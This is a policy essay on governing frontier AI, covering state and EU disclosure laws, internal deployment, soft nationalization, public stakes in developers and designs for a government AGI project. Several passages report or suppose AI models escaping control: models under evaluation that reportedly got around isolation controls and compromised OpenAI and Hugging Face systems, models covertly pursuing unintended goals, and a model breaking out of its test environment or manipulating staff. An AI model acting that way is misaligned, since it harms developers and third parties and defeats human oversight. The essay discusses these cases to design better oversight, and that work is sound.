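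An amendment lowered New York's maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and the New York Law Journal (2025) attributes the reduction to pressure from the governor. Even $10 million would have been less than four and a half hours of revenue for the developer in the example. Actual fines would often be below the maximum, since both the Commission and the state authorities must consider how serious a violation was. A ruling that a company lied about safety might also frighten customers more than the fine would.

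There has been little time to see whether these laws work. Neither New York nor Illinois could fine anyone under its act in 2026, because neither act was yet in force. The Commission could issue fines only from August of that year, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance. The number of fines by the end of 2026 is therefore weak evidence that developers comply or that regulators are timid.

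### Whether the rules protect large incumbents

Critics of regulation often suspect that big companies support it because it hurts smaller rivals more. A compliance program that costs $6 million a year would take 1% of revenue from a developer earning $600 million, but 0.03% from one earning $20 billion. The larger company may also have done most of the work already. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code of practice, which drew on its existing Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026).

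The state laws place most of the burden on large developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the New York act does not cover companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them. A startup selling a legal assistant built on another company's model, for example, has nothing to file as a frontier developer. Smaller companies that do train frontier models have lighter duties. The main civil penalties in New York and Illinois apply only to large developers, which also pay the administrative costs.

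Incumbents don't always welcome regulation. Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* that OpenAI opposed California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which included outside audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections. The company lobbied the governor to veto the bill, and he did. Salvaggio allows that OpenAI may have preferred federal rules or disliked the details, but either way it evidently didn't see the bill as an easy way to hold back competitors.

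The objection that regulation favors incumbents is therefore weak against the disclosure laws as written. It is stronger against mandatory testing before release, because a small company might wait months for a slot while a large one with regular contacts at the agency would know exactly what to prepare. OpenAI's deadline would limit the wait. Publishing the test methods would also help, as would barring developers' staff from writing the standards for tests their own models must take.

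Using revenue to protect small companies has a serious drawback. A well-funded developer could train a frontier model, sell nothing, and avoid the audit and the main civil penalties, unless its affiliates' revenue put it above the $500 million threshold. New York used a definition based on computing power before it adopted the revenue test. A better rule would count a company as large if it passed either threshold, since a developer that keeps its best model to itself may most need oversight.

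### Models that stay inside the company

Rules tied to release can miss internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the strongest models might never be released, because their most valuable use may be AI research itself. A company whose models speed up its research can build better models, which speed it up further. It might then keep its strongest system private to protect its lead, perhaps for as long as the system is in use.

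Stix and colleagues are most concerned about two dangers. A model doing AI research might covertly pursue goals its makers didn't intend and gain access to more resources. Or a small group in the company might use a very capable private model to gain economic or political power that no regulator could see. If models improved mostly through better software, outsiders monitoring chip purchases and data centers would get little warning. Both dangers depend on systems far more capable than those of early 2025, and Stix and colleagues present them as scenarios without estimating how likely they are.

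A review of more than 20 enacted and proposed laws in the United States and the EU found that the term "deploy" is often broad enough to include internal use. Several bills in Congress covered organizations that operate AI systems "for internal use." The enacted Colorado AI Act defines deploying a high-risk system as using it. Stix and colleagues also argue that the EU AI Act can reach internal deployment, because it covers supplying a system "for own use."

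The argument about the EU is doubtful for general-purpose models. Article 2 of the act covers "putting into service" for AI systems, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. The preamble says that the duties for models should not apply when a model is used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company that used a model only to improve its own research could make a good case that the rules didn't cover the model. If the model later reached European customers, the Commission could demand information about it, but the risky period might already be over.

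The New York and Illinois acts define deployment as making a model available to a third party, but they add separate duties for internal use. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, unless it follows another reasonable schedule. These duties cover models that never go on sale, which is an improvement on a rule that applies only to release. But the company assesses the risks and writes the summary itself, and neither act gives officials a right to test the model.

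The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of these rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company's models were undergoing internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, without any customer having to do anything.

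Even if the Illinois act had been in force, OpenAI might not have had to report the attack as a critical safety incident. The act counts theft of model weights or loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Another category requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get past controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. So the duty to report might have depended on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or merely exploited a security flaw. In its June blueprint, OpenAI proposes reporting incidents involving "deployed models," which might leave out models under evaluation. A better definition would include any serious escape from a test environment, even if no one is hurt.

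To close the gap, oversight would have to begin before a model is released. Stix and colleagues recommend that developers test for covert misbehavior before using a highly capable model internally, limit who may use it and for what, and share a description of its abilities and safeguards with relevant government agencies. They address their recommendations to companies, but a legislature could make some of them compulsory. Governments already oversee experimental aircraft, dangerous pathogens and nuclear reactor research before there is a commercial product.

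For AI, the trigger might be giving a model extensive access to training code or large amounts of computing power. The developer would then have to notify the authority and submit its test results. Inspectors could later check this submission against access logs, records of computing use and internal incident reports, and interview staff without managers present. OpenAI's proposed periodic assessments would provide some of this scrutiny, and embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a developer, could provide more. An inspector with legal powers could also require the company to show a model it would rather withhold.

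Even the strictest state law has an exception for federal activity, which matters if governments become more involved. In both New York and Illinois, the definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from lawful activity of the federal government. A developer's work for a federal agency might therefore fall partly outside rules that would apply to similar work for a private customer.

### Who would do the checking

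The value of a right to inspect depends on the inspectors. In June 2026, Ball gave a bleak account of the American position in *What Should Be Done*, a Hyperdimensional essay with a disclaimer that it did not represent OpenAI's views. He wrote that senior officials had fired a new head of CAISI, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of the appointment. According to reports he cites, much of CAISI's other staff spent a large part of the crisis over Anthropic's Mythos model under a stop-work order and could not communicate with other agencies. Ball also wrote that he knew nobody in the administration with frontier AI experience.

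OpenAI's deadline rule protects developers from a slow or obstructive agency. But it also means that a government could keep testing mandatory by law while leaving CAISI without the staff to do it, and every model would be released untested once its deadline passed. Congress could reduce this danger by letting CAISI send overdue evaluations to certified outside testers, and by allowing one short extension when early results point to a specific serious danger.

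New York and Illinois have partly solved the problem of funding oversight by charging large developers for the cost of administration. Hiring is harder because the people who can judge the quality of a safety test are the ones developers most want to employ. Illinois will rely on private auditors whom the developers choose and pay, which brings in expertise but gives auditors a reason to avoid upsetting their clients. A state agency could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning auditors from a registry and paying them from the fees it collects.

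The British government's AI Security Institute, launched in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a more encouraging example. It recruited technical researchers to test frontier models itself. In 2024 it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, though the two institutes cautioned in their joint report that they had limited time and resources. A public body can evidently attract skilled people and get early access to important models without owning a developer or licensing its products.

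But the institute relies on developers' agreement and has no statutory right to demand a model, decide how long to test it or search a developer's records for undisclosed models. Voluntary access may be enough for a product launch, when a developer has its own reasons to want a second opinion. But the institute can't ask to test a model in secret internal use unless it first finds out that the model exists.

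## The view that government control grows without ownership

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, predicted soft nationalization, in which the US government would add controls one at a time. They said they weren't recommending it, whereas the arguments for light-touch oversight and for binding rules are about what governments should do. They disputed a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that the government would soon merge frontier AI research into a "Manhattan Project for AI."

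### The argument

Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Private American developers lead the field and will be among the first to build AI that transforms society.
2. Such AI will affect national security and the balance of power, for example through autonomous weapons and cyberattacks.
3. The US government gives high priority to military and technological superiority, so it will want a say in how the technology develops.
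4. Full ownership would be expensive and legally difficult, and it might weaken the competition that put American companies ahead.
5. Smaller measures, used in combination, can satisfy nearly all of the government's security concerns.
6. Therefore the government will add controls as its concerns grow, and will take full ownership only as a last resort.

The argument depends mostly on premises 4 and 5. The cost of a takeover has risen since 2024. Investors valued OpenAI at about $1.25 trillion in a funding round in late 2026, and some expected Anthropic to be worth about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public, according to Arab48's *بمشاركة "سوفت بنك" و"إم جي إكس* (2026). Buying both at those prices would cost about $2.75 trillion. To take over Google DeepMind, the government would have to separate it from the rest of Google's business.

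An early critic answered that these obstacles matter only while officials see AI as a normal technology. A government that believed superintelligence would decide the future of civilization would find the money and change the law. The reply was that ownership and control are different, and that the government probably wants control only over certain matters, such as weapons, hacking and keeping technology from China. It could get that control and leave commercial products mostly alone. Politicians might also take three to five years to become as worried as AI safety researchers, and would try lesser measures in the meantime.

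That reply works well if officials mainly fear foreign spies or dangerous customers, since security rules and export controls deal with both. It works less well if they come to fear the developer's own executives or the AI itself. They would probably want the strongest controls available, and it would make little practical difference whether the government owned the developer.

### What the levers let a government decide

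Cheng and Katzke list thirteen sets of policy levers, each running from mild to intrusive.

| Levers | Examples, roughly from mild to strong | What the government can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring data, early access to models, officials stationed inside the company | What it sees, and how early |
| Management | Advisers, a joint committee, board seats, approval of executives | Who runs the company |
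| Joint projects | Contracts, research partnerships, merging teams into a federal agency | Some or all of the research goals |
| Development limits | Reports, approval of large training runs, licenses, a ban | Whether a developer may train a model |
| Customer limits | Customer lists, identity checks, approval of contracts, a state distributor | Who may buy access |
| Use limits | Reports on use, licenses, prohibitions | What customers may do with a model |
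| Computing power | A chip registry, caps, permits, state-owned clusters | Who can train, and on what scale |
| Personnel | Security clearances, limits on travel and later jobs, state employment | Who may do the research |
| Research secrecy | Classification, export controls, compulsory sharing, state-owned patents | Who may know how a model works |
| Cybersecurity | Incident reports, required practices, audits | How the company guards its weights |
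| Containment | Isolated test environments, human approval of certain actions, an off switch | How a model may run, and when it must stop |
| Shareholding | A minority stake, a special share with a veto, a majority, a full buyout | Anything from nothing to everything, depending on votes |
| Profits and tax | Limits on shifting profits abroad, a special tax, capped returns | How much money the owners keep |

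Only one of the thirteen sets involves owning a developer's shares, and most of the thirteen have precedents in other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations inspectors at nuclear plants, and in the 2008 financial crisis the government intervened in the leadership of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. American governments have been willing to use such powers, but each case rested on its own law and circumstances, so these precedents don't settle whether a president could do the same to an AI developer without Congress.

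Cheng and Katzke expect the government to use several policy levers together. In a hypothetical scenario set in late 2029, US intelligence agencies learn that China is developing swarms of autonomous combat drones. The government makes AI developers devote substantial resources to military AI, puts representatives on their boards and demands security clearances for key researchers. It also restricts the export of research and issues permits for advanced chips. Shareholders still own the companies, but officials influence what the companies research, who does the work and what hardware they use.

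In a more extreme scenario, set in 2035, a biotech startup develops an AI technique that makes bioweapons easy to design, so the government buys the startup and bans similar private research. The state can therefore fully own one dangerous company while controlling the rest of the industry through soft nationalization.

### Predictions that events could contradict

One prediction is that governments will try lesser controls before ownership. This would be wrong if the United States seized a leading developer before using most of the other controls available to it. Cheng and Katzke's discussion with readers also gave a rough timescale of two to five years for involvement to grow, which means between 2026 and 2029 if counted from 2024.

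They also expected controls to accumulate, but the record is uneven. President Biden's reporting requirement, one of the milder controls, ended under the next president, and the restrictions on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks. A simple test would be to count the binding federal powers over developers at the end of each year. If the number rose and fell with each president, "progressive" control would be the wrong description, even if some interventions were severe.

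The forecast also holds that national security drives state involvement. If so, new controls should mostly follow security scares. The 2026 talks about public shareholding don't fit this pattern well, because officials and companies presented shareholding largely as a way to share AI's wealth with an uneasy public. Cheng and Katzke had considered economic and social stability a less relevant motive.

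Their riskiest prediction was that the United States would not choose to slow frontier AI without an international agreement that included China. A lasting cap on the size of training runs, adopted by the United States alone, would refute this. A temporary ban on foreign access doesn't, since a developer could keep training models.

The general thesis is harder to test than these particular claims, because a supporter can count new controls as confirmation and explain their absence by saying that officials weren't worried enough yet. Testing it would require measuring official concern separately, perhaps from budgets, intelligence assessments and congressional hearings, and then checking whether controls followed.

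### Influence without a legal order

Most of the thirteen sets of levers involve formal powers. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an essay from March 2025, argues that officials could get a lot of control just by asking. In its scenario, a couple of visitors come to each leading developer and explain that their bosses would like to follow the company's progress toward AGI. They say that nothing is official yet and that nobody wants the spectacle of involving Congress or the president. They might also mention the laws against letting military technology reach foreign powers. As AGI seemed closer, officials could move from watching the work to steering it, and eventually to open legal control.

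The legal part of this argument is poorly supported. The writer disclaims expertise in government and law, and relied on AI chatbots to summarize the laws that might apply. But informal pressure can work even if the government would lose in court, because executives only need to believe that refusing would be worse for them than agreeing.

A public example came in November 2026, though at a chipmaker rather than a developer. Nvidia's board had rejected Jensen Huang's offer to return as chief executive after a scandal that raised national security questions. Administration officials then spent a weekend strategizing and offered the company assurances, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*. The board reinstated Huang. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," President Trump said, as quoted in WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen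 Huang as CEO*.

Nvidia was more careful in its statement. Mollman quotes the company in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* as saying that input from senior officials had made it confident there was no security risk. The board may also have had commercial reasons, since the shares rose more than 30% that day, so it is hard to say how much the pressure mattered.

The government had not taken a stake in Nvidia, but it had power over the company's exports because American rules required case-by-case approval for sales of certain AI chips to China. A request from an official who controls export licenses is hard to treat as friendly advice, even if nobody mentions them.

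Informal influence is also harder to challenge. A court could suspend the Pentagon's sanctions against Anthropic because there was a formal decision to review. A phone call gives a judge much less to review, and the public may never hear of it. This makes the essay's forecast hard to check, since successful quiet pressure would look to outsiders like the company's own decision.

Pressure on executives also has geographic limits. The essay notes that governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and missile technology moderately, but failed to control cryptography. A government that can steer every developer within its borders may still be unable to stop people elsewhere from using the same methods. The essay describes a real benefit in having fewer AGI projects, because each one is another chance for recklessness or misuse. But it also warns that state control could concentrate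 power in dangerous hands and make international competition more hostile, and it leaves open which effect is larger.

### The move toward public shareholding

Shareholding is the form of government control closest to nationalization in the ordinary sense. When the Financial Times reported OpenAI's proposal to give the Trump administration a 5% stake in July 2026, it was unclear whether other developers would agree to match it, according to GMA News' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration a 5% stake, FT reports*.

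The idea was already more than a year old, and Sam Altman had pitched it to the administration in 2025. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI* describes a plan in which the company would donate the shares to start a Public Wealth Fund. The fund would invest in a range of long-term assets for American citizens. One option was to pay every household a dividend, according to The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*. The parties had not settled any terms.

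The government's stake in Intel is a precedent for some of this, but that deal came under the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes chip manufacturing. A deal with AI developers would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The Trump administration had nonetheless acquired stakes in 41 companies by about the start of December 2026, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. An analyst at the institute complained that the administration had done so without congressional approval.

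India's government may take a stake in Sarvam AI, one of the country's leading AI companies, in return for public support, according to reports that Kalash mentions. The IndiaAI Mission provides domestic companies with funding and computing power, and a state that pays for part of the training can argue that it should own part of the result. OpenAI's proposed donation involves no such exchange, which is why an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it looked like a "political move" to win favor.

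### What a 5% stake would buy

Suppose a public fund holds 5% of OpenAI in non-voting shares. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the stake is worth $62.5 billion, and if the company pays $20 billion in dividends, the fund collects $1 billion. But if the directors approve the release of a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks, the fund can't vote against the release or replace the directors. Ordinary voting rights would help only in a close contest, since the holders of the other 95% can outvote the fund whenever they agree.

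If the government owned no part of OpenAI but could refuse it a license to offer the model abroad, an official could block foreign sales or allow them only after the company had strengthened the safeguards. The government would have changed what the company does without earning anything from the license.

Procurement gives the government a narrower kind of control. If the Pentagon pays a developer $1 billion for a version of its model, the Pentagon can insist on isolated servers and staff with security clearances. It controls the product it buys, but its influence over the rest of the company depends on how badly the company needs the contract. A developer can more easily give up a customer that provides 2% of its revenue than one that provides 40%.

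Real arrangements can combine income and control. The US government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto some corporate decisions without owning a majority. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* describes the reverse case, a licensing power that also brings in money. Under a January 2026 rule, companies that get permission to sell certain AI chips to China must give the government a share of the proceeds, estimated at 15% to 20%. The government therefore decides whether a sale is safe but earns money only if it approves the sale.

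Income from a stake is uncertain. OpenAI spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned in the first quarter of 2026, so a fund might wait years for a dividend and would meanwhile depend on the share price, which can change a lot. The government's Intel shares were worth as much as $61 billion before a selloff reduced them to about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

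Each household would also receive little. Divided among roughly 130 million American households, a $62.5 billion stake comes to about $480 each, if the fund could sell all its shares at that valuation. If it kept the shares and found a way to pay out 4% of their value every year, each household would get about $19 a year. Larger payments would require stakes in many companies or an enormous rise in the value of the shares.

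### Kalash's ring-fenced fund

Kalash accepts public shareholding if the state gives up most of the power that normally comes with it. The fund he proposes would be separate from any ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI, and the law would cap or suspend its voting rights. The fund would preferably have no board seats, and any directors it appointed would be independent, with a narrow financial mandate. It could pay dividends to citizens, as Alaska does with returns from its resource wealth, or finance programs such as public computing power and worker retraining.

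He adds protections against favoritism. Companies that gave shares would get no exemption from antitrust or liability law and no preference in government contracts. If one failed, the state would not have to rescue it. Where the state had provided money or computing power, it could also require the company to leave safety documentation with a third party and keep essential public services running.

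Companies might gain public legitimacy in return for giving away shares. Kalash thinks a 1%, 2% or 5% stake could serve as "political insurance" against harsh regulation or a forced breakup, and he recognizes that this is also the danger. If a company gives away shares because it expects gentler treatment, denying the fund votes doesn't remove the problem, because the favor would come from regulators and politicians, who don't need the fund's votes to grant it.

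### Shareholder, customer and regulator

The worry about a government that is both shareholder and regulator grows if it is also a customer. A customer wants low prices, a shareholder wants high profits, and a regulator may have to stop the sale. If an order to withdraw a dangerous model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% public stake would lose $6.25 billion on paper, and officials would know this when deciding whether to issue the order. If the fund paid dividends to every household, voters would also have a small reason to oppose the order.

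Michael Bloomberg, the founder of the media company Bloomberg, shares the worry and predicts cronyism in a column summarized in ChinaTechNews' *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan* (2026). Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. Mike Masnick is harsher. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), he sees the OpenAI proposal as payment to avoid attacks by the president.

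One reply is that governments already profit from the companies they regulate. The US corporate tax rate is 21%, so the Treasury may gain more from a developer's success than it would from a 5% stake. But the tax applies to every profitable company, whereas a stake in OpenAI would give the government a reason to prefer OpenAI to Anthropic. If every leading developer gave 5%, as Altman suggested, the government would have less reason to favor one over another. It could still want to protect all of them from newcomers and free models.

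Kalash's separation of roles would reduce the conflict in everyday decisions. A fund manager who can't speak to regulators can't ask them to delay an investigation. The separation is weakest for the president, who appoints the regulators and can see the fund's value as easily as anyone else. An independent safety regulator whose head the president couldn't easily dismiss would protect safety decisions better than any limit on the fund's votes.

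### Whether "nationalization" is still the right word

The other main objection is that the word loses its meaning if it covers every policy. In his R Street Institute essay, Thierer uses "soft" nationalization for equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships, while Cheng and Katzke use it mainly for growing control without ownership. A passive 5% stake would therefore be a central example for Thierer but a minor one for Cheng and Katzke, because it would give the government almost no control. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the term can obscure as much as it clarifies.

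Because of this confusion, a person who would accept safety inspections might reject them if they were called "soft nationalization." When a reader raised this point, someone replying on Cheng and Katzke's side conceded that the term doesn't fit many individual levers well, especially monitoring and oversight, but argued that people still need a name for the broad middle ground between leaving developers alone and taking them over.

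The name is useful if it describes the combined effect of many controls. A reasonable test is whether officials can routinely overrule developers on major questions, such as which models to train and who may use them. Executive Order 14110 would fail that test because it only required reports. A non-voting stake of any size would also fail. The package in the 2029 scenario would probably pass, even though the government would own no shares.

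## The case for and against a government-led project

Futurism reported that Sam Altman said in March 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project," though he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory. Such a project would put officials in charge of the goals and pace of research, going well beyond the separate controls that make up soft nationalization.

People want a government-led project for different reasons. Some want the United States to build superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, before China does. Some don't trust the owners of today's AI developers, and others hope one careful project could replace several hurried ones. A project built to beat China might satisfy only the first group.

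### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, published a series of essays on AI called *Situational Awareness* that June. In one of them, *IV. The Project*, he predicts "some form of government AGI project" in the United States by 2027 or 2028.

He thinks no government would leave superintelligence to a startup if it could design new weapons and a lead of a few months could decide a war. He argues that startups can't keep out Chinese spies, and that a chief executive shouldn't command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. He also doubts that ordinary regulation could cope with a year in which the situation changed every week.

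Aschenbrenner expects the government, the developers and the big cloud companies to form a joint venture, perhaps through defense contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, though he allows that the military might employ the researchers directly. The leading developers would merge more or less voluntarily. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, the Senate would confirm the key officials, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies would contribute. Countries outside the alliance would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. Once the danger had passed, companies would return to civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

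He expects the government to act late, and cites the atomic bomb as a precedent. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, officials set up a committee on uranium, but the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research. The full effort began in December 1941. A government can therefore look uninterested for two years and then move very fast.

No government-led project existed by early December 2026. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reported no new laws in the eleven weeks since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for more oversight. The forecast of "some form" of project still has two years to run, so this doesn't refute it, but the wording is loose enough to cover a large defense contract. A fairer test would be whether, by the end of 2028, the leading developers have merged and their core researchers work at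 a secure site.

*AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) questioned the assumption that AGI was so close. If AGI takes longer, the pressure on Washington will presumably build later too. Aschenbrenner also has money at stake, since he founded an AGI investment fund after leaving OpenAI, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. But a forced merger could hurt such a fund as easily as help it.

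In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought reject the claim that a single project is inevitable. They agree that the government will want to be heavily involved, but argue that it can contract with several developers at once. Even with rising costs, there may be room for more than one project. If building AGI cost $100 billion and the market for it were worth $250 billion, two developers could each pay the full cost, take half the market and still make a $25 billion profit.

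### Two designs for a project

In a 2025 study, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the government has centralized AGI development and asks how to make the result less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the government should centralize it.

Her most important proposal is a civilian board of technical experts. Congress would give it binding authority over the training of models at a new scale and over their use inside the project. The president would nominate the members and the Senate would confirm them, as they do for the board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities. The nuclear board has at most five members, no more than three from one party. The Department of Energy can reject its recommendations, but the AGI project couldn't reject the new board's decisions. The new board would judge only technical safety, and the president and other officials would still decide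 how to use the AI and whether to negotiate with China.

Under the board, one team would audit the project's compliance with its own rules, and another would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each stage of development. Hastings-Woodhouse keeps the risk estimates separate from decisions about which risks to accept, because people who want to go ahead may convince themselves that the risk is low. The analysts who track foreign AI projects also wouldn't work for the people building AGI, who would have a motive to exaggerate how close their rivals were.

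Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading companies. He models it on the F-35 fighter jet program, which the United States led with Lockheed Martin as the main contractor, and in which allies got access partly according to what they paid. He puts the program's initial cost at $400 billion, about what he expects a data center able to train the largest models of 2030 to cost. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overruns.

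The partnership would start with a pilot. The members would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a computing cluster in the United States and train one frontier model. If that went well, they would pay for a larger cluster and then decide again every year or two. The US government would make the final decisions, but allies and companies could object or leave. Companies could still profit, which Belfield considers essential because the government would need their willing help. Like Cheng and Katzke, he thinks cost and legal obstacles make outright nationalization unlikely.

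Belfield ranks the partnership against a purely private project and a purely American government project on seven qualities. He places it first for legitimacy, safety, low risk of misuse, peacefulness and avoiding a hostile race, second for security and last for feasibility. Its low feasibility rank matters a great deal because the partnership can offer its other advantages only if the governments agree to create it.

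He expects that the allies' ability to leave will restrain Washington. Allies could withhold, for example, the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories needed for advanced chips, but their influence would shrink as the work progressed. If an ally left after the partnership had trained a powerful model, it could refuse to supply the next cluster, but the existing cluster would still be in the United States.

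### The argument for public ownership

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for nationalization because he distrusts the companies' owners. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and says that it can't be left to oligarchs while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on it. Outsiders can't see what the companies are doing, so they can't tell whether the companies are building an extinction machine or exaggerating their products' power to attract investors. He finds it nihilistic to keep working on a technology that one believes might kill everyone, and cites a senior researcher at Anthropic who puts the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%.

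Ackerman also attacks a draft law, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't legalize smaller harms, and a company could still be sued or prosecuted for them. His complaint about secrecy is much stronger, but strict outside inspection would also address it without a change of ownership.

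Public ownership can take forms other than a military project. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim offers the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, as an example. In 1921 Henry Ford tried to buy government factories and lease a dam on the Tennessee River, promising cheap fertilizer and a million jobs. Congress turned him down, and the authority later ran the dams for the public. An AI version could own computing power, electricity supply and data, along with models for sensitive work such as codebreaking. Private companies could rent computing power from it as factories buy electricity. This would suit opponents of private monopoly better than a secret project would, but it wouldn't settle who decides when a model is too dangerous to train.

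### Who could do the research

A researcher on a secure government project would need a security clearance, which can mean answering questions about money, sex and drugs, and asking permission before going to a conference abroad. Many secure sites admit only citizens, sometimes only people born in the country. Close relatives in hostile states are also a concern, because a foreign government could threaten them. Belfield describes the rooms as cramped, windowless and often stuffy, like shipping containers. Staff may have to leave their phones outside and work without their usual collaboration software.

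These rules would exclude people the project needed. A former technical employee of a frontier developer, writing as jhallard, reports in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a meaningful share of staff at such companies hold visas or dual citizenship. The government could make exceptions, but each one would weaken the reason for the rules. It could also divide the work so that only people near the weights or the most important methods needed a full clearance. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests something similar for her verification team, which would sit outside the main project so that it could hire more freely and work with other countries.

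Clearances don't stop every spy. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a German refugee with British citizenship, and several of the other spies were Americans.

### What they could publish

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a precedent for controlling knowledge itself. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, except what the Atomic Energy Commission chose to release. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government, whereas most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them.

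Courts have rarely tested this idea. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer had pieced the information together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information.

A similar law for AI might forbid publishing a method that halved the computing power needed to train a frontier model. It would be much harder to write. A bomb design has few uses besides bombs, but a better way to train models also improves translation and medical software. The basic methods are already public, and researchers in Paris or Beijing could discover the next one for themselves.

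Aschenbrenner notes that developers have already stopped publishing their most important methods, so a secrecy law like the nuclear one would have a larger effect on staff who leave. California doesn't enforce agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor, so a researcher can leave one developer and take a great deal of experience to another. Under a secrecy law, using some of that experience in the new job could be a crime. University researchers might also have to submit papers to a government office before publishing them.

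### Protecting the weights

Better protection for model weights may be the simplest argument for a state project. RAND defines five levels of security, and the top two are meant to stop capable governments. According to Belfield, no company had reached even the third level in 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer, though it warns that a national project wouldn't be easy to secure. In Belfield's partnership, American security agencies would protect the buildings, networks and staff.

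Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the agencies couldn't do this for several companies as well as for one, though they admit that they aren't security experts. A single project would have fewer separate systems to attack, but it would also be a more tempting target, and foreign spies might start earlier and try harder. If it employed more people than the companies it replaced, it might be easier to infiltrate. Hadshar and Davidson expect centralization to help more against criminals and small states than against China, which has both the skill and the motive to keep trying.

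### Who sees the results, and who can stop a run

Officials would learn more about safety tests in a government project, but the public would probably learn less. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that teams report at regular intervals, after each large increase in effective compute, and whenever a model shows an ability on a fixed list. The reports would go to the board, named officials, the auditors and the risk team. For emergencies, she suggests copying a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 for urgent warnings. In its first year, the system cut the time these warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

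Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, even a junior engineer could stop a training run at once if she noticed the model trying to break out of its test environment. She would tell a colleague on duty, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. She might then have an hour to justify the halt in writing to the auditors and the risk team. A longer halt would need approval from increasingly senior people, ending with the board. The president could also order a stop, but only by contacting the colleague on duty, because the data center would have no connection to outside networks and so no remote off switch.

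Restarting would be harder than stopping. The technical team would have to present a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system is safe for a particular use, and more than a simple majority of the board would have to accept it. The team would need this approval four times for each model:

- before training starts;
- after the main training, before the team refines the model;
- before anyone uses the model inside the project;
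- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody may know how to write a convincing safety case for very advanced models by the time someone can train them. She concludes that the project would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. She would also limit how much AI could speed up the research. If AI made the work 30 times faster, human reviewers might need 30 times as many hours each month to keep up.

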